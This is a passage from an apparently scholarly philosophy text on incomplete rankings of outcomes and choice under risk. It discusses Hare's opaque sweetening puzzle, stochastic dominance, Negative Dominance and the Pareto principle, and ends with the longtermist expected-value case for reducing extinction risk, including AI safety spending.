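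| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular box | A | B |
| Large box | B+ | A+ |

Each box gives her an even chance of either trip, and the large box also gives her a dollar. The large box therefore stochastically dominates the regular one. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails. The first gamble gives a higher chance of getting at least $2 and at least $4, and the same chance of getting at least $1 and at least $3.

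When some outcomes are unranked against each other, the outcomes can't all be placed in a single order from worst to best. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) instead take each possible outcome in turn and compare the options' chances of giving something at least as good. Both boxes give a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and the same for B. Only the large box gives any chance of something at least as good as A+ or B+.

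This definition needs a small correction. Suppose T is better than both A and B, and D is far worse than either. A coin toss between T and D has a 50% chance of an outcome at least as good as A and a 50% chance of one at least as good as B, just like a coin toss between A and B. Because it also has a 50% chance of T, the definition counts it as better, despite the 50% chance of D. To avoid this, we also have to compare the chances of reaching combined levels, such as "at least as good as A or at least as good as B". The toss between A and B is certain to reach that level, while the toss between T and D has only a 50% chance. The large box still counts as better under this stricter test, because it replaces each outcome of the regular box with an improved version that has the same probability.

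But suppose the traveller considers what she would prefer if she knew how the coin had landed. On heads, the choice is between A and B+, and she does not prefer B+. On tails, it is between B and A+, and she does not prefer A+. So she already knows that the large box will not give her an outcome she prefers to the one in the regular box. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this reasoning Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, if it is permissible to have preferences on which one gamble's outcome is not preferred to the other's in any state of the world, then it is permissible not to prefer that gamble.

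The two principles can conflict only if some pairs of outcomes are unranked. In a complete ranking, an outcome that is not better than another is equally good or worse, and a gamble whose outcome is equally good or worse in every state cannot stochastically dominate the other gamble.

### Overall prospects or one state at a time

Hare leans towards a view he calls prospectism, on which only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the states in which they occur. To apply it, we take every complete utility function consistent with the traveller's existing preferences. She should prefer one gamble to another if it has the higher expected utility on every function. The large box passes this test because the dollar adds utility to whichever trip she gets. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader also sides with overall prospects, and argues for using stochastic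 dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable.

One argument for prospectism is that the traveller has a reason to take the large box, namely the dollar, and no reason to take the regular one. The regular box might contain the ski trip, but so might the large one. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a version with higher stakes. A rescuer can save one person in three hours or a different person in two and a half, but does not know who is in which place. Even if he would have no preference once he knew, it is hard to see why he should not go where he can save someone sooner.

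Hare contrasts prospectism with deferentialism, which lets people adopt the attitude they know they would have if they were better informed. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar idea. In her example, a donor wants to take cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, and the two donations are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. If she drives east, she can also give a lift to a man with a heavy suitcase. Every admissible value function gives a higher expected value to driving east, but Schoenfield thinks driving west is permissible too.

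Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only because it helps us bring about value. The donor knows that driving east will not lead to a better outcome than driving west, so under a theory that requires her to drive east, she must do something she has no interest in. Schoenfield calls this an "expected-value fetish". But the example may not support this argument, because the donor does care about the man with the suitcase, and his comfort does not seem to matter less because she has forgotten where the offices are.

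Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any option whose outcome in every state is no worse than the outcomes of the alternatives. They restrict it to cases where the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states, since otherwise a fatalist could use it to justify ignoring an air-raid siren. They regard it as similar to ordinary dominance but weaker, and therefore hard to reject.

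Doody doubts the comparison with ordinary dominance. Two options that are each at least as good as the other in every state are equally good in every state, so nothing that matters separates them. When their outcomes are unranked in every state, something else, such as a dollar, may still favour one option. But Doody also rejects prospectism because of a different choice, in which the traveller can pay ten cents for the large box or roll a die for free. One face of the die gives her the regular box, and the other five the large one.

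| Choice | Die picks the large box (5 in 6) | Die picks the regular box (1 in 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | a trip and 90 cents | a trip and 90 cents |
| Roll | the same trip and a dollar | the other trip and no money |

Rolling gives her 83 cents on average, so prospectism requires her to pay. Yet rolling will probably give her a better outcome than paying and cannot give her a worse one. Doody thinks this is a reason to roll, and that prospectism gives it no weight. His Principle of Predominance permits an option that is never worse than any alternative and, compared with each, is better in some state.

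This case counts against comparing expected values, but not directly against stochastic dominance. Paying does not stochastically dominate rolling, because only rolling gives any chance of a trip and a full dollar. Someone could therefore hold that the traveller must take the large box in Hare's puzzle but may roll the die in Doody's.

Doody admits that such a compromise has its own problems. Suppose the large box contains several dollars, and we can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket to the regular box. The ticket has such a tiny chance of winning a million that the traveller would rather have the dollar. If we add the dollar, the regular box never does better than the large one, so she should prefer the large box. If we add the ticket, the regular box is never worse and might be much better, so she may choose it. She may therefore choose the regular box with the ticket but not with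 the dollar, even though she prefers the dollar to the ticket. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody argues that no decision theory for such cases can meet all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Francis and Gustafsson defend the verdict of stochastic dominance in Hare's puzzle. They begin with what they consider the best argument for Statewise Maximality, the Argument from Full Information. The traveller can be certain that she would not prefer the large box if she knew everything. If she can be certain of that, she is permitted not to prefer it now.

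They grant the first claim, provided that learning how the coin landed would not change her preferences over outcomes. The second claim depends on a principle of deferring to one's better-informed self, and they show that no unrestricted version of this principle can be right. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. A fully informed person would prefer whichever gamble gives A+, but before the toss, indifference is clearly the right attitude.

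A supporter of deference might limit it to positive attitudes, such as preferring one option to another, and exclude negative ones, such as not being indifferent between them. But a fully informed person would have a positive attitude too, because she would prefer one of the two gambles to the other, and before the toss we should not prefer either one. Limiting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose also fails. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that she would think one of the bets better than not betting if she were fully informed, but in some cases of this kind she should still not bet.

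In each of these examples, what the informed person would think of a particular option depends on how the coin lands, but in Hare's puzzle the traveller would have no preference between the boxes either way. A supporter of deference could therefore allow it only when the informed person would have the same attitude to each pair of options in every state. The counterexamples do not refute this narrower principle, so an opponent would need a direct argument against it.

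### What it means to care about outcomes

The other defence of the second claim, which is close to Schoenfield's argument, is that decision theory should help us get outcomes we prefer, and the large box cannot do that. Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes matter most, but think this idea supports the large box once we make it precise.

It cannot mean that we should always choose the gamble more likely to give the outcome we prefer, since a 40% chance of a very large prize can be worth taking. We might instead add up how much better or worse one gamble does in each state, weighted by probability, and count a state as neutral when its outcomes are unranked. But then a gamble that is better in one state and unranked in all the others would be better overall. Bales and colleagues endorse a principle of this sort, which they call Strong Competitiveness, and it leads to cycles. Here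 are three gambles on three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other states. In the same way, the second is better than the third because of state 2, and the third is better than the first because of state 3. So the gambles form a cycle in which each is better than the next, even though all three give a one-in-three chance of each of A+, A and B.

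Doody's weaker principle can also conflict with stochastic dominance, as a variant of the table shows. Suppose A+ is A with an extra dollar, and we add a cent to every outcome of the second gamble. The second gamble now stochastically dominates the first. But the first still has a better outcome in state 1 and is unranked against the second in the other states, so Doody's principle permits choosing it over the second.

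On Francis and Gustafsson's own reading, any reason to choose a gamble must come from reasons that favour its outcomes. They illustrate this with a person who could be a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and adds a dollar to her salary either way. Fulfilment favours the first gamble on tails and the second equally strongly on heads, so it cancels out, but pay slightly favours the second. If lawyers earn $50,000 more than poets, the first gamble pays $49,999 more on heads and the second pays $50,001 more on tails, so the second pays a dollar more on average.

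Francis and Gustafsson say that a view which ignores this has an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends on whether one outcome is better overall and not on what makes outcomes good. They say the same of Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. Their reading assumes that we can add up pay and fulfilment separately across states. Schoenfield, replying to a similar argument of Hare's, warns that reasons interact in complex ways and do not always add up as expected. That warning has some force when goods depend on each other, but in this example an extra dollar is worth having in either career.

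### The argument from the Sure-Thing Principle

The direct argument against Statewise Maximality relies on transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, and does not require adding up reasons. The Sure-Thing Principle lets us ignore any state in which two gambles give the same outcome. The argument also assumes that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, it does not matter which of two equally likely states gives which outcome. For example, a person should not care whether she gets an apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse.

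Let A be an apple, B an orange and C poison. A and B are unranked, and both are better than C in every respect. Consider four gambles on three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | C | B | A |
| Third | B | C | A |
| Fourth | B | A | C |

- The first and second gambles both give B in state 2, so we can ignore that state. They differ only in which of the other states gives A and which gives C, so they are equally good.
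- The second and third both give A in state 3 and differ only in where B and C fall, so they are equally good.
- The third and fourth both give B in state 1 and differ only in where A and C fall, so they are equally good.

By transitivity, the first and fourth gambles are equally good. Both give C in state 3, so we can ignore that state too. This leaves a gamble that gives A in one state and B in the other, and a gamble that swaps them. These two must also be equally good.

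To apply this to Hare's puzzle, suppose we swap the vouchers in the regular box, so that it contains B on heads and A on tails. The swapped box is exactly as good as the original. The large box contains B+ on heads and A+ on tails, so it is better than the swapped box however the coin lands. By transitivity, the large box is also better than the original regular box.

A supporter of Statewise Maximality has to reject one of the assumptions, and none of them is easy to give up. No step in the chain swaps A directly with B, so doubts about unranked outcomes don't obviously justify rejecting any particular step. If she says it matters which state gives the apple and which gives the poison, she gives up almost entirely on reasoning from overall chances. The Sure-Thing Principle has well-known critics, because it conflicts with the way many people value certainty in the Allais paradox. But doubting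 only the last step, in which we ignored state 3, would not be enough. If we improve A and B in the fourth gamble and keep all three states, that gamble is better than the first, although its outcome is not better in any state.

Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling for people whose preferences have gaps, but they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality. They also consider the worry that if we can compare A with C and B with C, we must be able to compare A with B. They reply that an apple and an orange are both better than poison, but the amounts by which they are better need not fall on a single scale.

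### Expected value on every value function

The argument settles Hare's puzzle but does not provide a general rule for ranking gambles. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a theorem about such a rule, the expected multi-utility rule, in 2004. Leonetti's *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (2022) restates and extends the theorem. Under this rule, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on every admissible value function. It is better if its expected value is also higher on at least one. The rule applies the intersection ordering to expected values and ranks Hare's boxes as prospectism does.

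The theorem derives the rule from conditions on the ranking of gambles, which do not include completeness:

- Reflexivity and transitivity: the ranking is transitive, and every gamble is at least as good as itself.
- Independence: for any gambles p, q and r, p is at least as good as q exactly when a given chance of p and otherwise r is at least as good as the same chance of q and otherwise r.
- Continuity: if each gamble in one series is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the two series approach p and q, then p is at least as good as q.

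Independence and transitivity are enough to rank the boxes. Since A+ is better than A, an even chance of A+ or B is better than an even chance of A or B. Since B+ is better than B, an even chance of A+ or B+ is better still. But this will not persuade Schoenfield or Bales and colleagues, because the theorem describes a gamble only by the probabilities of its outcomes, so "A on heads and B on tails" and "B on heads and A on tails" count as the same gamble from the start. We need the argument with apples and poison to show that we can treat them alike.

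Leonetti shows that if the outcomes can be listed one by one, a ranking of gambles with finitely many possible results meets the conditions exactly when some set of value functions represents it. If there are too many outcomes to list, as when welfare can take any value on a continuous scale, some rankings that meet all the conditions cannot be represented by any set of value functions.

Suppose two value functions give A the values (10, 0) and B the values (0, 10), and an improvement adds 1 under both functions.

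| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| A+ | 11 | 1 |
| B+ | 1 | 11 |
| Regular box: even chance of A or B | 5 | 5 |
| Large box: even chance of A+ or B+ | 6 | 6 |

A is unranked against B+, and B against A+, but the large box has a higher expected value on both functions.

The disagreement is less minor than the dollar makes it look, because the improvement can be much larger. If it adds 9 on both functions, B+ is worth (9, 19), which is still unranked against A at (10, 0), and A+ is still unranked against B. The large box is now worth (14, 14) and the regular box only (5, 5), yet Statewise Maximality still permits someone not to prefer the large box. Permission to be neutral about a loss this large on every admissible function is harder to accept than the odd requirement to prefer a gamble that cannot give a better outcome in any state.

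Expected multi-utility also leaves some options unranked, such as A for certain, worth (10, 0), and the large box, worth (6, 6). Bales and colleagues compare A+ for certain with a gamble that gives A in one state and B in the other, and think the traveller must take A+. But if the states are equally likely, the two options are worth (11, 1) and (5, 5), so the rule does not rank them.

Like Levi's rule, expected multi-utility needs value functions that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Taking the square root of every score would put the Romans' mixed plan ahead of the coin toss between housing and temples. The same change leaves the large box ahead of the regular one, because stochastic dominance depends only on how the outcomes rank. An evaluator who has only the ten threshold orderings of populations can therefore compare risky populations by stochastic dominance but cannot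 calculate expected values.

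## Two people and two careers: an argument that rankings must be complete

Someone who compares gambles by their overall chances can take the large box in Hare's puzzle and still leave the ski trip and the beach trip unranked. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024, revised April 2025), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue that leaving options unranked causes problems when a choice affects more than one person. An earlier version was titled *Share the Sugar* (2024), after Hare's paper.

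Their example begins with Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. As an artist she would have a creative outlet and no boss, and as a banker she would have financial security and chances to travel. Neither life seems better for her, and adding $1,000 to either salary would not change that. Let A be the artist's life, A+ a slightly improved version of it, and B the banker's life. Both A and A+ are unranked against B.

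Now suppose that a fair coin decides the careers of two people. In one gamble they always get different careers.

| Different careers | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B |
| Second person | B | A |

In the other gamble they always get the same career, and the artist's life is the improved one.

| Same career | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First person | A+ | B |
| Second person | A+ | B |

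Both gambles give each person an even chance of either career, but the same-career gamble offers a slightly better version of the artist's life, so it seems better for both people. Yet an outcome with one artist and one banker seems neither better nor worse than one with two bankers, or one with two artists, even if the artists have the better version of that life. No outcome of the same-career gamble is better than any outcome of the other gamble, so it is hard to see how the same-career gamble could be better.

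### The two principles

Each of these thoughts relies on a general principle.

- Negative Dominance: one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other.
- Weak Pareto for gambles: suppose everyone has the same chance of existing in both gambles. If one gamble gives each person prospects at least as good as the other does, and gives someone better prospects, then it is better overall.

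The Pareto principle defines "better prospects" as stochastic dominance over possible lives, so it does not depend on how much risk people should accept. It does not apply when a choice changes anyone's chance of existing, so it leaves open how existence compares with non-existence.

Negative Dominance is weaker than Statewise Maximality. It compares every outcome of one of Hare's boxes with every outcome of the other, whereas Statewise Maximality compares the boxes one state at a time. The large box might contain an improved ski trip and the regular box a plain one, so Negative Dominance allows the large box to be better. Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance in general, so people who reject Statewise Maximality for conflicting with stochastic dominance can't reject Negative Dominance for the same reason.

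Tarsney and colleagues defend Negative Dominance by imagining a person who knows all the probabilities and whose preferences match how good the outcomes are. If she prefers no outcome of one gamble to any outcome of the other, they see no reason that could require her to choose the first gamble. But if the first gamble were better, she would be required to choose it.

### Deriving the contradiction

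The proof improves only one person's life and needs three further assumptions:

- Richness: any finite group of people could have any combination of lives, and any probabilities over a finite set of outcomes make up a possible gamble.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are unranked, then the outcomes are unranked too.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make one person's life in it slightly better, or else slightly worse, and leave it unranked against both.

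The pair (A, B) is the outcome in which the first person has life A and the second has life B.

1. Suppose that A and B are unranked.
2. (A, B) and (B, A) each differ from (A, A) in one person's life, and each differ from (B, B) in one person's life. By Incomparability Transmission, all four pairs are unranked.
3. By Small Improvements, we can improve one life in (A, A) to get (A+, A), which is still unranked against (A, B) and (B, A). (If only a worsening is possible, the argument works the same way with the gambles reversed.)
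4. By Richness, there is a gamble between (A, B) and (B, A), and another between (A+, A) and (B, B). Every outcome of one is unranked against every outcome of the other, so by Negative Dominance neither gamble is better.
5. The second gamble gives the first person an even chance of A+ or B instead of A or B, and gives the second person the same prospects as before. By the Pareto principle, it is better.

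Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so if we keep the other assumptions, A and B cannot be unranked.

Someone might object to step 3 that (A+, A) is better than (A, B), because it is better for the first person and not worse for the second. But a rule that approves every change that is better for someone and worse for nobody leads to cycles when lives are unranked. In the sequence (A+, B), (A, A+), (B+, A), (B, B+) and back to (A+, B), each outcome is better than the next for one person and unranked against it for the other. A usable Pareto rule for outcomes has to require that a change be at least as good for everyone, and the change from (A, B) to (A+, A) does not meet that condition.

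Richness and Small Improvements are also hard to reject, because the proof needs only one case of this kind. Denying that either principle holds in general would not block the proof unless it ruled out every such case.

### From careers to populations

The same proof works if B stands for not existing. One gamble then creates exactly one of the two people, and the other creates both or neither. Suppose a life has welfare 5, the improvement raises it to 6, and critical levels range from 2 to 8. The table gives the value of each outcome at the two ends of that range.

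| Outcome | c = 2 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One person exists, at 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Both exist, at 6 and 5 | 7 | −5 |
| Neither exists | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of both or neither | 3.5 | −2.5 |

Creating one person is unranked against creating both and against creating neither. But an even chance of creating both or neither has a higher expected value than creating one person when calculated at either end of the critical range, and therefore at every level in between. Each person has an even chance of existing in either gamble, so the Pareto principle applies, and it gives the same ranking. A critical-range theory that compares expected values in this way must therefore violate Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues point out that Gustafsson's theory of undistinguished lives is one such theory.

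Gaps can also come from a conflict between total welfare and equality. To cover these gaps, the proof replaces the two people with two separate groups and the two lives with two ways of distributing welfare within a group. One might give everyone a modestly good life, and the other might give half the group excellent lives and the other half mediocre ones. If the coin gives the groups different distributions in one gamble and the same distribution in the other, with one life slightly improved, the same contradiction follows.

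This version assumes that swapping one distribution for the other leaves the outcomes unranked, whatever happens to everyone else. An evaluator who adds up welfare on one value function and square roots of welfare on another will accept this, because the rest of the population cancels out on both functions. An egalitarian might deny it, since the right distribution for one group could depend on how well off the other group is. But the proof needs only one pair of distributions that behaves this way in the four outcomes of the two gambles. Tarsney and colleagues say they cannot think of a plausible theory that leaves some outcomes unranked but lacks such a pair.

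They also argue that if outcomes have a complete ranking, gambles should have one too. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two populations will exist. We replace the population on tails with an equally good one of different people, then move those people to heads, so that both groups exist if the coin lands heads and nobody exists if it lands tails. Everyone has the same prospects as before, so the Pareto principle says the new gamble is exactly as good as the old one. If we do this to two gambles, we can compare them by comparing the populations they produce on heads. The proof covers all gambles with finitely many outcomes and probabilities that are fractions. It would rule out gaps in the ranking that come from accepting several attitudes to risk, but it needs more assumptions, including transitivity, stochastic dominance, and the claim that any level of value could be reached with different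 people.

### Lederman's conflict with Independence

Negative Dominance also causes trouble for a person choosing alone. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She does not rank gaining four apples for two oranges against keeping what she has, nor does she rank gaining four oranges for two apples against it. A coin toss between these trades gives her one extra apple and one extra orange on average, which she would certainly like. But since she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the coin toss either.

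Lederman proves that this conflict arises even without assuming that a gamble over several goods is worth the average amount of each. He needs only the much weaker assumption that a gamble in which a single good varies is worth its average, together with Independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes how they rank. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

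1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is exactly as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, an equal chance of all four is also exactly as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement adds four pieces of fruit and takes nothing away, so the gamble is now better than no change.
4. Regroup the results. (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so an even chance of them is worth (−2, 4). (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is worth (4, −2).
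5. An even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is therefore better than no change, although neither trade is.

The result holds even if the consumer values some apples more than others and is not neutral about risk. It is enough that each gamble over a single good is exactly as good as some amount of that good between the gamble's best and worst results. The consumer can also rank many trades between the two goods, as long as some trades in each direction remain unranked.

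Lederman responds by keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence, and he shows that such a theory is consistent. He thinks averages lose information about which amounts go together. A coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same average as one between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), but a person might reasonably prefer only the second toss to what she has. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Lederman also asks whether such puzzles show that rational preferences have to be complete.

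Giving up Independence does not avoid the contradiction in the case of the artist and the banker, because the argument there never uses Independence. A theory with Negative Dominance and the Pareto principle can be consistent if lives are completely ranked, but it becomes inconsistent once two lives are unranked. So a person who leaves careers unranked could follow Lederman's approach when choosing fruit only for herself, but would still face the contradiction when choosing for two people.

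### Giving up Negative Dominance

Most defenders of gaps have good reason to reject Negative Dominance instead. Francis and Gustafsson give an example in which a new employee can either take $160,000 a year with 35 days off, or let a coin toss decide between $100,000 with 55 days off and $200,000 with 5. The coin toss gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the sure offer is better by $10,000 and 5 days. If each dollar matters as much to her as any other dollar, and each day off as much as any other day off, she would presumably take the sure offer.

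She need not prefer the sure offer to either package in the mystery offer. It pays $60,000 more than the long-holiday package but gives her 20 fewer days off, so it is better only if a day off is worth less than $3,000. It pays $40,000 less than the high-salary package but gives her 30 more days off, so it is better only if a day off is worth more than about $1,333. Suppose she accepts any value from $1,000 to $4,000 per day. The table converts holidays into money at three of these rates.

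| Offer | $1,000 per day | $2,000 per day | $4,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure offer | $195,000 | $230,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | $155,000 | $210,000 | $320,000 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | $205,000 | $210,000 | $220,000 |
| Mystery package, on average | $180,000 | $210,000 | $270,000 |

The sure offer is unranked against each possible package but better than the mystery offer at every exchange rate between money and time. Under Negative Dominance, she cannot rationally prefer it. A supporter of the principle could reply, as Lederman does about the fruit, that she will never receive the average package. But she already takes that into account, because she values money and time separately and does not care how they combine. It is hard to believe that a person with these values cannot rationally prefer the sure offer.

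Francis and Gustafsson's other counterexample involves populations. Suppose one outcome has a million people, and two alternatives have happier people, one with half a million and the other with one and a half million. On a theory that doesn't rank populations that differ this much in size, neither alternative is better than the original. But a gamble with an even chance of each alternative has the same expected population as the original and a certain gain in quality of life, which is a good reason to call the gamble better.

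In both cases, and in the case of the two careers, on every value function some outcome favours the better gamble, but that outcome can differ from one value function to another. With the careers, for example, suppose one value function scores an artist's life at 10 and a banker's at 0, another does the reverse, and an improvement adds 1 on both. We add the two people's scores.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
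|---|---|---|
| One artist and one banker | 10 | 10 |
| Two artists, one with an improved life | 21 | 1 |
| Two bankers | 0 | 20 |
| Even chance of two artists or two bankers | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Two artists are better than one artist and one banker on the first function, and two bankers are better on the second. Tarsney and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker principle for people who want to allow incomplete rankings. Under it, one gamble is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. This principle keeps much of the appeal of Negative Dominance, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that it is consistent with the Pareto principle when gambles have finitely many outcomes.

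Some defenders of gaps between lives cannot reject Negative Dominance without changing their own view. Statewise Maximality implies Negative Dominance, because if no outcome of one gamble is better than any outcome of another, the first gamble is not better in any state. Schoenfield, Bales and colleagues, and Doody all let people be neutral when a gamble is not better in any state, so they are committed to Negative Dominance. To keep the gaps, they would have to reject the Pareto principle or one of the auxiliary assumptions.

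### Giving up the Pareto principle

Some egalitarians already reject this form of the Pareto principle. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin gives two people 10 units of welfare each on heads and none on tails. Another gives 11 units to the first person on heads or to the second person on tails, and nothing to the other. Each person has better prospects in the second gamble, so the Pareto principle favours it. But the first gamble guarantees equality, and an egalitarian may care more about this than about slightly better prospects for each person.

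This objection doesn't easily carry over to the two careers. In the original pair of tables, the gamble that the Pareto principle favours always gives both people the same life. To block the argument there, an egalitarian could say that two artists are better than an artist and a banker because they are more equal. Negative Dominance would then allow the same-career gamble to be better. Tarsney and colleagues answer that we could improve a life in the different-careers gamble instead, but the Pareto principle would then favour the less equal gamble, and the egalitarian could reject it for her usual reason. Her position is therefore consistent, but it requires her to say that the artist and the banker are unequal even though neither is better off than the other, which looks more like a preference for uniformity than a concern for equality.

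Another reason to doubt the Pareto principle is that a gamble may not be good for anyone at all. People benefit from the lives they have, not from lives they might have had. Someone who accepts this can say that an outcome is better when it is better for everyone, but deny that the same is true of prospects. According to Tarsney and colleagues, Ralf Bader, who noticed the central puzzle independently, would reject the Pareto principle. Rejecting it means saying that a gamble can fail to be better even though it improves some people's chances and worsens nobody's. That is hard to accept for someone who thinks policies should be justifiable to the people they affect.

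The Pareto principle and Negative Dominance cannot both hold without exception, even if the ranking has no gaps. In one counterexample, there are possible groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on, and a random draw decides how many of them exist, starting with the smallest. The chance of exactly one group is 1/3, and each larger number of groups is two thirds as likely as the one before. In the first gamble, people in the last group to exist have welfare −1 and everyone else has welfare 1. With three groups, for example, three people have good lives and four have bad ones. The total is always −1, yet each person who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. A second gamble swaps the good and bad lives, so the total is always 1 and each person who exists has only a one-third chance of a good life. By the Pareto principle, the first gamble is better. But on the total view, every outcome of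 the second is better than every outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the first gamble is not better.

The example involves infinitely many possible outcomes and populations of unlimited size, so someone could restrict either principle to finite cases. Still, the example weakens the argument for completeness, because we have to limit one of the principles anyway. The weaker version of Negative Dominance also fails here, so it will not satisfy people who accept the Pareto principle without restriction.

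### Giving up the gaps

Tarsney and colleagues admit that it seems backwards to use principles about gambles to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. We normally decide how good lives are first and then work out how to choose under risk. If two lives are unranked, we should perhaps adjust our principles about risk to fit.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend comparability without relying on gambles. They argue from how comparative expressions such as "better than" work in language. They treat apparent gaps as cases where it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct, much as Broome does.

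On this reading, someone can accept that "better" is complete and still use the intersection ordering to list the comparisons that are definitely true. Negative Dominance holds on every complete ranking in the table of careers. It fails only if we replace "better" with "definitely better", and the defence of Negative Dominance doesn't support that stronger requirement. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for people who think the gaps are real or reflect a range of permissible preferences. They have to reject Negative Dominance as a claim about betterness itself, and the job offer gives them a good reason to reject it.

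## Preventing extinction or saving lives now

A charity or a government can spend money on lowering the risk of human extinction or on helping people alive today. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, often favour the first because so many people might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a demanding version of this view in *The case for strong longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contains a later version of the argument and work by critics.

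### The expected-value case

Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill use this as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future. They multiply the effect of various projects on the risk of catastrophe by the number of future lives at stake. Their most cautious estimate of that number, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, with no settlement of space and no conscious computers. Their main estimate is 10²⁴.

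| Lives gained per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, only the work on AI beats bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates.

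These figures depend on the total view and on the assumption that future lives are good on average. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the conclusion also holds for people who are averse to risk, give priority to the worse off, or reject the total view. But they set critical ranges aside in a footnote, and they say the argument fails if we give even modestly less weight to welfare because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, an endless steady stream of welfare counts for about as much as its first hundred years would without discounting. If 10¹⁴ people are spread evenly over a million years, they count for about as much as 10¹⁰ people living now. An evaluator who accepts several value functions, one of them with such a discount, may no longer be able to rank preventing extinction above saving lives today.

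### When each future life has a range of values

Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives. On average, the project adds 100,000 lives. A rival project helps people alive today and yields 10,000 units of welfare. The evaluator thinks that adding a future life could be worth anything from −1 to +3 units. (She would get this range if future people had a welfare of 5 and she accepted critical levels from 2 to 6.)

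| Value of each future life | Project's value with 10¹² future people | With 10¹⁴ | With 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1,000 | −100,000 | −1 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 3 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

With 10¹⁴ people, the project is worth between −100,000 and +300,000 units, so it is unranked against the rival. It would be better on every weighting only if every admissible value of a future life were above 0.1. (The project also protects people alive today, but a one-in-a-billion cut saves only eight of them on average.)

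If there will be fewer than about 3.3 trillion future people, saving lives now is better on every weighting. With 1 trillion, for example, the project to prevent extinction is worth at most 3,000 units. Above that number, the two projects are unranked however large the future is, just as survival and extinction were when average welfare fell inside the critical range.

A larger future population can settle the comparison if every admissible value for adding a life is positive. If those values range from 0.05 to 3, the extinction-prevention project is better on every weighting once there are more than 2 × 10¹⁴ future people. So the size of the future supports the longtermist case only with an argument that adding these lives is good on all reasonable views.

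### Average welfare with a large background population

Some value functions seem to make the number of future people matter much less. The average view, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Creating new people is better on the total view if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. It is never better on the average view, because raising everyone brings the average to 2, while no number of new people can bring it above 1.5.

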